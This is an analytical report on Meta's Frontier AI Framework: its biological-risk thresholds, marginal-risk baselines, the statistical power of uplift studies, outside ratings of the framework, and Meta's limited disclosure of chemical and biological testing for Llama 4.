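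The model's abilities have not changed since Meta paused work on it, and novices could still use it to do the laboratory work. Only Meta's account of the path to a weapon has changed. That change may be reasonable. If a cell really cannot get the material, the laboratory work was never sufficient for a catastrophe, and the original rating was too high.

But the change also affects later models. By definition, a model in the high category does not enable any scenario that Meta considers "potentially sufficient to produce a catastrophic outcome". The model in the example still enables TS.1.2, so it can be high only if Meta stops treating TS.1.2 as sufficient by itself. After that, enabling TS.1.2 is no longer enough to make any other model critical. Each time Meta uses the procedure, the critical category becomes harder for the next model to reach.

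Meta sets no limit on how often it can do this, and in biology there will usually be another barrier to find. An attacker has to obtain materials, make the agent, produce enough of it and release it, and a language model cannot do all of that for a novice. Barriers can also disappear, for example if a supplier relaxes its checks or another AI model becomes good at finding ways around them. Meta says only that it "may choose to reevaluate" models after it revises the framework.

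The blanks in the last column are common in policies of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve such policies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They found that most companies use discretionary wording for major steps such as pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say or a veto. For Meta, the uncertainty about who decides matters most at the update stage, because whoever approves the new scenario also makes it possible for work on the model to restart.

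### The case for the rule

Meta has good reasons to look for other barriers before abandoning a model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles such as getting access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. It concludes that crossing the usual biological threshold should mainly prompt more assessment or more safeguards. Ending a project because of one test could waste a useful model when the catastrophe was never possible. Meta also promises to pause development while it investigates.

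The reclassified model also stays inside the company. To publish the weights, Meta would have to reduce the risk to moderate, which is difficult when anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. So even some readers who thought the stop rule would be easy to avoid saw the framework as a real commitment. They took Meta to be promising, in effect, not to release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and to protect such a model reasonably well against attempts to get around its safety training if it offered the model through a hosted service. This reading is more useful because, for biological misuse by outsiders, the important line is the one between high and moderate, with the stop rule as a backstop. However, the strength of the promise depends on the quality of Meta's test for significant uplift.

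A top-level threshold may still be reachable even if no model has reached it yet. OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023 and rated no model "Critical" for more than two and a half years. Then, on 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests had confirmed the rating by 1 September. In one test, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, then judged them sufficient to release the model with limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

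Astra shows that tests before release can trigger a company's highest threshold and that the company may slow down as a result. It is weaker evidence about Meta's threshold, because OpenAI's threshold is based on what a model can do, and the danger in this case was cyberattacks. OpenAI did not have to show that no other model could find the same flaws. OpenAI also kept the "Critical" rating after deciding that its safeguards were good enough. Under Meta's 2025 table, a model with adequate safeguards for its planned deployment would not have been critical.

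Meta has come closer to its middle level, high risk. In October 2026, it could not rule out that its Muse Wonder models posed a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk moderate or lower.

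## What counts as significant uplift when other AI models are the baseline?

A model that gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario reaches Meta's "high" level, which would block an open release. Under the 2025 framework, Meta measures that uplift against a control group that can use existing AI models. A model that is very useful to an attacker therefore gives no uplift if an existing model would be just as useful. Meta set no figure for how much uplift is significant, so its senior staff decide case by case.

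### How a dangerous model could pass

Suppose a rival has published the weights of a model that can guide novices through a dangerous laboratory protocol, and Meta then builds an equally good one. In an uplift study, the control group uses the rival's model and the other group uses Meta's. Both groups perform the same, so Meta finds no significant uplift, rates its model moderate and may release it. An early reader of the framework pointed out this loophole. If the control group had used only textbooks and the internet, Meta would probably have rated the same model high.

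The result also depends on how attackers can access the existing model. If a rival company offers it only as a hosted service with good filters, it gives attackers little dangerous help, and an equally capable open-weight model would add a lot. An uplift study would show this only if the control group used the hosted model with its filters on. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers for their AI group, which makes sense in a study of what models can do. If Meta did the same for its control group, it would find no uplift, even though attackers could not get the rival's model without filters. The framework does not say which version the control group should have.

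The Frontier Model Forum reads the "existing tools" in Meta's "net new" criterion as including other frontier models, so existing models also affect which dangers Meta considers. If a rival's model enabled low-skilled people to produce known weapons, CB 1 would arguably no longer be net new, and Meta could take it off its list of dangers.

### The case for comparing with existing models

Marginal risk is researchers' term for the risk that a release adds to what already exists. The idea was popular well before Meta wrote its framework, largely because much of the early work on dangerous AI had no comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which had one Meta employee among its 25 authors, sets out six steps for analysing marginal risk. An analyst should identify the threat and the attacker, describe the risk that exists without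 open models, describe the existing defences, show what open models add, consider how easily society could defend against the addition, and state the remaining uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study, for example, showed that an open model could give accurate information about pandemic viruses, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues also cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to such information compared with the internet. Zhang and colleagues later found large gains on computer-based tasks, so those two results are now out of date. It is still right to require a comparison, because a model that only repeats Wikipedia does not make anyone more dangerous.

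The same reasoning applies when the existing resource is another AI model. If an equally capable open-weight model is already on thousands of computers, an attacker who cannot get Meta's model will use that one, and nobody can recall it. Withholding Meta's model would prevent little harm, but other people would lose its benefits. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company can run an open model on its own machines. Scientists can repeat an experiment on an open model years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to increase competition and give more people a say in how AI behaves.

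The Frontier Model Forum also warns, on commercial grounds, that a standard fixed at one date could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that companies could not keep to it for long without industry-wide rules. A fixed standard also doesn't account for increases or decreases in danger that are unrelated to AI.

The US government used marginal risk when it considered whether to restrict open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments, including one from Meta that recommended comparing open models with closed models and with older technology. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) adopted a similar comparison and added that the marginal risk of future open models should include only the risk they add beyond open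 models already released. It concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

Both works support Meta's baseline less than they seem to. NTIA was asking whether the government should treat open models more strictly than other technology, which calls for a comparison, but Meta has to decide whether one particular model is safe to publish. NTIA warned that its approach does not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist. Kapoor and colleagues similarly cautioned that their six steps are not a complete method for deciding on a release, partly because the steps do not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

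The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also compares a model with others, but uses the comparison to decide how much testing the model needs. It treats the added risk as minimal if a model only reproduces abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. It recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below them. It also acknowledges that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm an open-weight model may eventually do.

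### When an equal model still adds risk

The argument that an attacker would simply use a competitor's model depends on assumptions about attackers. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined these assumptions in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in London. They looked at companies that weaken their safeguards because a competitor's are weak, but a company that releases a model because a competitor's is just as capable relies on the same assumptions.

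Attackers would have to know that the other model can help them, and they may not. A terrorist might choose a famous model over a more dangerous one that few people have heard of, so a release by a company as well known as Meta could matter even if a specialist could find an equally dangerous model elsewhere. Attackers would also have to be able to switch easily, and some models need more computing power or technical skill than others. Finally, using both models would have to help attackers no more than using one. Williams and colleagues think this last assumption is unlikely to hold, because one model may be strong where the other is weak.

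A company also has to know how capable its competitor's model is. Meta can download and test a model with open weights, but a hosted model is harder to assess when its developer publishes only selected results. Companies have trouble measuring even their own models. Williams and colleagues point to Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Under competitive pressure, a company may overrate a rival's model, and with Meta's baseline that mistake would make the company's own model look safer.

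If the existing model is closed, its developer can also withdraw it or add filters later, while the new open-weight model will remain available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore accepts other models as one useful comparison, but not as the only one. It especially warns developers against justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope". Meta's definition does not exclude its own earlier models, and Meta's assessment of Code World Model used its own Llama 4 Maverick as one of three comparison models.

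### Which year's resources?

Developers disagree about what the control group should have. In mid-2025 the Frontier Model Forum collected its members' biological thresholds and their approaches to choosing a baseline, which included the following:

| Company | What it compared a model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | Online resources at their 2023 level |
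| Amazon | Other publicly available research or existing tools |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Meta | Existing resources, including other AI models |

OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, so any help from a modern chatbot counts as uplift. Meta's baseline improves whenever anybody releases a better model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these pre-AI and post-AI baselines and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Its main worry about post-AI baselines is that every new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. (Meta has since changed its baseline, in the 2026 rewrite.)

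Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to relax their safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would do so only after rigorously confirming the facts, and only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Both companies would be making a public exception to their policies, whereas under Meta's 2025 definition the competitor's model becomes part of the control group's resources and Meta does not have to announce anything.

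A pre-AI baseline also has practical problems. Volunteers in the control group may see the AI answers that search engines now put above their results, or ask a chatbot for help at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, suggests that researchers may have to bar the control group from some websites or find other workarounds. A control group that cannot use AI also looks less and less like a real attacker. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by estimating the baseline from history. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses past incidents, statistics and expert judgement to estimate the risk without language models, then estimates what the models add.

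### How small steps add up

In a hypothetical example, 10% of untrained volunteers succeed at a harmless stand-in for a weapons-related task using only the internet. Developers then release five models, one after another, which raise the success rate to 14%, 18%, 22%, 26% and 30%. Each developer compares its model with what was already available and finds an improvement of four percentage points. If reviewers consider four points too small to be significant, all five models pass, even though together they triple the success rate.

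The five models could come from one company or several. If there are several, company A can cite B's model when it publishes its own, and B can cite A's when it publishes the next, each truthfully saying that its own step is small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already warned that developers might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. Williams and colleagues add that the least careful company can end up setting the standard for everyone, and that a large step by one company can suddenly lower that standard.

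Other industries also compare new systems with old ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a European transport rule that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That rule raises safety, or at least stops it from falling. Meta's comparison does neither, because a model can pass while being slightly more dangerous than the last one, and it then becomes the standard for the next. Old open-weight models also stay in circulation after a new release, whereas a new railway signalling system usually replaces the old one.

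Some critics reject judging an AI model by how much risk it adds to that from existing models. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers with a careless virus laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Most people would want that laboratory closed however many others were equally careless. Marginal risk can even be lowest when total risk is highest. If three laboratories each have an independent 80% chance of starting a pandemic within ten years, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and closing one lowers it only to 96%. Each laboratory therefore adds only about three percentage points, but that does not justify letting it continue.

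A defender of Meta's baseline can reply that the harm in the five-model example comes from the individual steps. If a four-point increase is too much, reviewers should block the first model, and the series never starts. This is a fair reply, but it works only if reviewers can detect a four-point increase.

### How many people would a test need?

A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group of a trial is

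n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the control group's true success rate and p₂ is the other group's. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that if the model made no difference, one trial in twenty would wrongly show that it did. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, the trial will detect it four times out of five.

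For the comparison between the fifth model and the internet alone, p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.30. The term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, the squared difference is 0.04, and n is about 59. For the comparison with the fourth model, p₁ is 0.26 and p₂ is still 0.30. The term in brackets rises only to about 0.40, but the squared difference falls to 0.0016, so n is about 1,970. Detecting a difference one-fifth as large therefore requires a trial more than thirty times larger.

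| Model | Success rate | People per group, against the previous best | People per group, against the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| Second | 18% | 1,310 | 292 |
| Third | 22% | 1,560 | 143 |
| Fourth | 26% | 1,780 | 87 |
| Fifth | 30% | 1,970 | 59 |

As models become more dangerous, uplift gets easier to detect against a fixed baseline but, in this example, harder to detect against Meta's. It gets harder because the gap between each new model and Meta's baseline stays the same size while success rates move closer to 50%, where results vary most by chance.

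The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, which would be enough to detect the whole rise from 10% to 30% but far too few to detect any single step. Detecting the last step, from 26% to 30%, would take about 3,940 people, or 26 times as many. If the control group had the fourth model, a trial with 153 people could reliably detect an improvement only if the new model raised the success rate from 26% to about 47%.

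A smaller trial could mislead. With 59 people in each group, a developer would have only about an 8% chance of detecting the increase from 26% to 30%. Even if the trial measured exactly four points, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 points worse to 20 points better, so the result would fit both a useless model and a very dangerous one. Reviewers could truthfully report no statistically significant difference, and readers could easily mistake this for a finding of no "significant uplift" in Meta's sense. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what their uplift studies have enough power to detect, which would at least let readers see the problem.

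### Testing on a release schedule

Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial took 39 laboratory sessions of four hours each. Eight weeks is about as long as the gap between Meta's framework and the release of Llama 4, and recruiting participants and analysing the results takes additional time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also describes direct observation of participants as necessary for both safety and data collection. No developer is likely to run such a trial with nearly 4,000 novices for every model.

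If a competitor releases a better model in the seventh week, the control group no longer has the best existing AI. Under Meta's definition, the developer should restart the study with the better model as the baseline, and its own model would then show less uplift. A model that Meta had kept in-house as "high" could therefore become releasable without any change to the model. Supporters of the comparison would accept this, since withholding the model would no longer prevent much. But a "high" rating may then last only until a less careful developer releases a comparable model.

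Researchers can get some of the information more cheaply by scoring how far each person gets through a task, which usually tells them more than whether the person finishes. They can also run a small study mainly to see where people get stuck. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that strict rules about statistical power matter less in descriptive studies of this kind, though large ones are still preferable. If novices with the old model always fail at the same step and novices with the new model get past it, reviewers have learned something important from a few dozen people.

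A developer could also add a third group that has no AI. In the five-model example, three groups of 59 would be enough to show that the fifth model helps people do far more than they could with the internet alone, even though the study could not distinguish it from the fourth. Reviewers would then see both the total uplift and the increase over the previous model, or at least how uncertain that increase is. They would still have to decide which of the two matters for the release.

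### No number for "significant"

Meta's framework defines significant uplift circularly, as help that "significantly enhances performance on key capabilities or tasks". A numerical limit would also need a baseline. The third model in the example would be the first to cross a limit of ten percentage points above the internet alone, but none of the five would cross a limit of ten points above the best existing model.

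Reviewers would also have to choose between percentage points and ratios. The first model raises success from 10% to 14%, a ratio of 1.4. The fifth also adds four points, but its ratio is only 1.15, so it looks less important although it helps just as many additional people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute figures for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attacks.

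Meta has a reasonable excuse for not giving a number, since nobody knows how to convert success at a harmless laboratory task into the probability of an attack. A precise limit might imply knowledge that does not exist. Other companies also leave "significant" undefined, which the Frontier Model Forum says could make their standards hard to compare. Stelling and colleagues scored every company they examined below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders could verify.

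However, a company can set a rule for one study without having a universal number. Hong and colleagues publicly registered their trial before the participants started, and registered their statistical plan before learning which results belonged to which group. Meta could likewise announce in advance which AI models its control group will use and what result would make a new model "high". The 2025 framework does not require this, so senior decision-makers can decide what counts as significant after seeing the results, and outsiders have no figure to check that decision against.

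## How did analysts and scoring projects rate the framework?

Outside raters gave Meta's framework low scores, but they rated most other companies lower. They liked its threat scenarios and its promise to stop development. They marked it down for vague thresholds and for having no independent check on Meta's decisions.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues produced the most detailed of these assessments, a study of twelve company frameworks. They drew up 65 criteria based on how aviation, nuclear power and banking manage risk. On each criterion, a company could score 0% (the framework did not mention the subject), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% (its treatment was exemplary). The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance. One researcher scored the first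 three groups and another scored the fourth, then two more checked the results for consistency.

The scorers assessed only the text of the frameworks, leaving out model cards and research papers. They reasoned that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a model card may describe something a company did once. Counting the other documents would also have favored large companies, which publish more.

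Meta came fourth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and G42.

| | Meta | Median of the twelve | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 21% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Cohere came last with 8%.

Meta did best on risk modelling, where its threat scenarios and causal paths earned 41%, the highest score of any company. It also scored highest for looking for new dangers after release, because it described workshops with experts and said it might add new kinds of risk to its framework. But Stelling and colleagues pointed out that this process starts only when a model can enable a whole threat scenario, so it could miss harmful abilities below that level. They also noted that Meta published its criteria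 for including a risk without explaining why the risks it left out did not meet them.

Meta's 22% for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, was also the highest score. Most of the credit came from Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes, which earned 75% on the criterion for describing a tolerance in words. That seems generous, since Meta listed outcomes to prevent without stating how likely one would have to be before it found the risk unacceptable. Meta even got 10% on a related criterion for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks.

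Meta's thresholds scored 50% for defining risk levels in words, the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and 0% for defining them in numbers. Meta scored 10% for specifying how effective its safeguards against misuse would have to be, because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate" without saying what moderate meant. It scored 75% for stating its security aims at each risk level, but 10% for describing the measures that would achieve them. Meta also promised to stress-test its safeguards, but only for models it was not considering for external release, which would exclude a model like Llama 4.

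Governance was Meta's weakest group, and only Google DeepMind, Magic and Cohere scored lower. Meta earned 75% for explaining fairly clearly how it decides whether to release a model. But it scored 0% for internal audit, board oversight and protecting employees who speak up, and 10% for using external auditors.

### What the word "uniquely" cost

Meta's promise to stop developing a critical model scored 50%, and no other company scored higher. Stelling and colleagues called the commitment clear but objected to the words "uniquely enable" because they define the danger relative to what already exists.

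They seem to have scored this promise more generously at first. SaferAI, where they did the work, published earlier ratings in July 2025. Meta's total then was 22%, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). The appendix to the later paper still lists that total, along with a score of 75% for the promise to stop. Lowering that one score to 50% is enough to explain why Meta's risk analysis score fell from 30% to 27% and its total fell to 21%.

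So the word that does most to narrow Meta's top threshold probably cost it 25 points on one criterion and less than one point overall. The published weights explain why:

- The promise to stop development counts for about 3% of the total.
- Numerical risk thresholds count for about 2%. If Meta had defined "significant uplift" with a perfect set of numbers, its total would have risen from 21% to about 23%.
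- Governance counts for 25%. If Meta had copied the best governance provision on each criterion from the other eleven companies, its total would have risen to about 36%, ahead of Anthropic, without any change to its biological thresholds.

The total is therefore a poor guide to whether the thresholds would work. The scores and comments on individual criteria are more useful, although they contain some mistakes. For example, the paper's summary of Meta's strengths describes its risk thresholds as "more clearly quantitatively defined" than other companies', but the detailed table gives Meta 0% for defining them quantitatively.

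SaferAI had also rated Meta in October 2024, before the framework existed, and called its risk management "very weak", as Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024). According to MLex, Meta's score rose from 14% in that round to 22% in 2025. Publishing a framework presumably helped, but the two scores are not strictly comparable, because SaferAI considered all of a company's public documents in 2024 and only its framework in 2025.

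### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies as a whole. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), staff collected evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public sources and partly from a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about. They could weigh the indicators within an area however they liked, and the Institute averaged their grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

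Meta's overall grade has improved since the first edition, when it got an F with 0.65 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, as Tom's Guide reported in *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. That edition came out before Meta had a framework. Meta had a D by the winter 2025 edition and got a D+ with 1.32 points in summer 2026.

Meta also rose from sixth place to fourth over those last two editions, but it would have come fourth even if its grade had stayed at a D. This is because Z.ai, which had been just above it, fell to a D-, and xAI fell to an F.

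The overall grade is a poor measure of the framework, because the framework falls mainly under one of the six areas graded. Meta's D- for current harms, for example, partly reflects a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Its best grade was a C- for its safety framework, which placed it fourth behind Anthropic (B-), OpenAI (C+) and Google DeepMind (C).

For this area, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's four groups of criteria, along with evidence SaferAI supplied, but its own experts did the grading. The evidence covered both Meta's 2025 framework and the 2026 rewrite, so the C- applies to the two together.

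The experts credited Meta with "strong threat modeling" but considered the framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks, "despite this being a severe threat vector". The Index doesn't explain this criticism, which is hard to reconcile with the praise because half of the catastrophic outcomes in Meta's 2025 threat modeling concern chemical and biological weapons. The experts also thought that Meta covered too few kinds of risk, did not disclose its thresholds and gave its board no power over releases. The Index recommends that Meta make its thresholds measurable and set up a way to audit compliance.

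The experts also thought that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened its promise to pause development. Axios made this retreat the main story of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Checklists and the Seoul pledges

METR compared the same twelve companies by recording which of nine elements, such as thresholds and security for model weights, each framework contains, but it did not grade them. Meta's framework had all nine, as did those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft. These six companies were also the top six in Stelling and colleagues' study, although Amazon tied with Microsoft.

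A simple checklist can therefore separate fuller frameworks from thinner ones, but it can't show how good each element is. For example, METR records that Meta says when it will test its models. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 0% for test frequency because they were looking for a fixed schedule, with a new round after a set time and after a set increase in computing power. Both assessments are reasonable. METR also lists Meta's "uniquely enable" test under capability thresholds, without commenting on how much harder it might be to meet than another company's threshold.

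Sixteen days after Meta published its framework, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced its Seoul Commitment Tracker and concluded that most of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every component of their Seoul pledge. This strict standard groups very different companies together, since Meta had published a framework and Mistral had not. The verdict on Meta is still plausible, because the signatories pledged that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

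### Where the raters agree

Both graded assessments found that Meta is good at describing how a catastrophe could happen but weak on independent oversight, and that its thresholds are hard to measure. The Center for AI Policy made similar complaints about the wording of the critical level.

The agreement between these ratings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its framework grade. SaferAI's criteria come from a model of good risk management that some of the same researchers had proposed. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, one place above Meta's, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. A company that takes SaferAI's advice is likely to include what SaferAI looks for, even if the scorers don't favour it.

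The raters disagree about whether Meta's framework is better than Google DeepMind's:

| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, framework text | 21% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, framework grade | C- | C |
| Future of Life Institute, overall grade | D+ | C |
| AI Lab Watch, overall score | 5% | 20% |

AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. Its figures here are as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, who attribute the difference in ratings to what each project counts. Their own scoring rewards explicit promises, while Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Broader ratings also include safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better.

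That can't fully explain why the Index also scored Google DeepMind higher on frameworks alone, but its experts read newer versions of both texts and could choose their own weights. Stelling and colleagues' one-point gap is also tiny. Changing their score for Meta's promise to stop development by one step on their scale would change Meta's total by almost as much.

### Do the scores reward paperwork?

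Stelling and colleagues largely accept the objection that a company can raise its score by writing a longer document. They check whether a framework describes a process, so a badly designed process can score as well as a good one. They also don't check whether a company keeps its promises. They cite xAI, which committed to sharing test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five with the most capable models got the best score. Those companies may have better ideas, but they may also find promises easier to make because they expect never to have to carry them out. The scores can also understate a company's practices, since a company with careful internal procedures and a short public document would score badly.

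The Index should benefit from looking at companies' conduct as well as their documents. It includes safety incidents, benchmark results and whether outsiders tested a model before release. But the Future of Life Institute can't verify most of what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that even a good grade would not certify that a particular model is safe to use.

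There is still a good case for scoring the text, because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written down, and precise wording lets them notice when a promise gets weaker. Stelling and colleagues could show that xAI had weakened its framework because the later version uses "may" where an earlier one used "would". The wording now also has legal weight, because California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though this gives companies a reason to promise less.

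A score for the framework's text is best read as a measure of how far outsiders could hold Meta to account. Meta's 21% is low, but the standard was demanding. A company that took the best provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have scored only 51%.

Meta answered the Institute's questionnaire for the summer 2026 Index but does not appear to have replied publicly to its scores. The framework contains a partial defence, that the science of evaluation is too immature for numerical thresholds, and the scores give this some support. On risk analysis, the group of criteria that includes thresholds, even a framework combining every company's best provisions would have scored only 28%. Meta scored 27%, so it could not have improved much by copying its competitors.

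The same defence does not apply to governance, where the best provisions combined scored 75% and Meta scored 15%. Banks and nuclear operators have used internal auditors and board risk committees for decades, and Meta could have adopted both without any advance in the science of testing AI.

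## What did Meta report about biological testing of Llama 4?

Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for chemical and biological risks, but did not disclose which tests it ran, how the models scored or what it concluded. It also did not mention its Frontier AI Framework, published two months earlier, or assign the models one of the framework's three risk levels.

Meta released two Llama 4 models on Saturday 5 April 2025, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta invited people to download both from its own site or from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also previewed a third model, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta had already trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth.

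Anyone who downloaded the models from Hugging Face had to enter a name, date of birth and organisation and accept a licence. But the licence lets people modify the models and pass on copies, so the form gave Meta little control over who ended up with the weights.

### Two sentences on chemical and biological weapons

Meta published the model card on Hugging Face together with the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). The card has a passage headed "Critical Risks", which covers child safety, cyberattacks and "CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials). The heading does not refer to the framework's "critical" level, and the framework does not cover child safety.

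In its two-sentence CBRNE entry, Meta reports that it used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to test whether the models would meaningfully help attackers plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. It says it also did more red teaming and testing for violations of its content policies. Despite the heading, neither sentence mentions radiological, nuclear or explosive materials.

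The entry on cyberattacks is more informative:

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Expert-designed and other targeted evaluations; red teaming | Threat modelling, then challenges that test the capabilities an attack would need |
| Capabilities tested | Not stated | Automating attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, automating harmful workflows |
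| Comparison | Not stated | Unnamed "peer models" |
| Scores | None | None |
| Conclusion | None | No risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes" |

Meta does not explain the difference. Its question about weapons is close to the framework's test for significant uplift, but the card does not include the answer.

Readers also cannot tell which version of the model Meta tested for weapons risks. Elsewhere in the card, Meta describes testing Llama models for common uses, such as chatbots, together with a content filter called Llama Guard 3. It does not say whether the filter was also on during the weapons tests. If it was, the results would reveal little about the risk from open weights. Tests for content-policy violations would also reveal little about that risk, because they depend on safety training that can be removed. Refusals may not stop many people anyway. In the trial by Zhang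 and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

It is also unclear who did the testing. The card lists the red team's specialities as cybersecurity, attacks on machine-learning systems, "integrity" and multilingual content, but not biology or chemistry. Meta consulted subject-matter experts when it set the team's goals, and the phrase "expert-designed" suggests that specialists wrote some of the tests. Biologists may well have played a large part, but Meta does not give their number, names or employers.

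The missing conclusion is not evidence of a bad result. The framework allows Meta to release only models that it rates moderate, so if Meta followed the framework, it must have found no significant uplift. But this reasoning infers the test result from the release, so it cannot help anyone judge whether the release was justified.

### Did the framework apply to Llama 4?

It also depends on whether the framework covered Llama 4, which is uncertain because the framework's two definitions of its scope conflict.

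Scout and Maverick did not exceed the frontier, and Meta did not really claim they did. In the launch post, Meta called each the best model "in its class" at handling both text and images, and said Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and was comparable to DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding. The framework's appendix covers only models that exceed the frontier, so both were probably exempt.

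It is more debatable whether Maverick *matched* the frontier, which would be enough under the framework's opening section. Meta's most impressive figure was a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site that ranks models by having users choose between pairs of answers. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *llama does not look good 4 anything* that this score ranked second. But the version on LMArena was not the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena complained that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Mowshowitz, who also collected poor results from several independent benchmarks, placed Meta among the companies "clearly not on the frontier".

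One commenter on Mowshowitz's post came to a similar view by estimating how much computing power Meta had used. A standard approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Maverick has 17 billion active parameters, which are those it uses for any one token (a short piece of text). Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The commenter put GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 3 × 10²⁶, more than a hundred times as many. The figures for those three are guesses, and the calculation makes Maverick look weaker than it is because it ignores what the model learned from Behemoth. Still, the gap is so large that it would have been surprising if Maverick had matched them.

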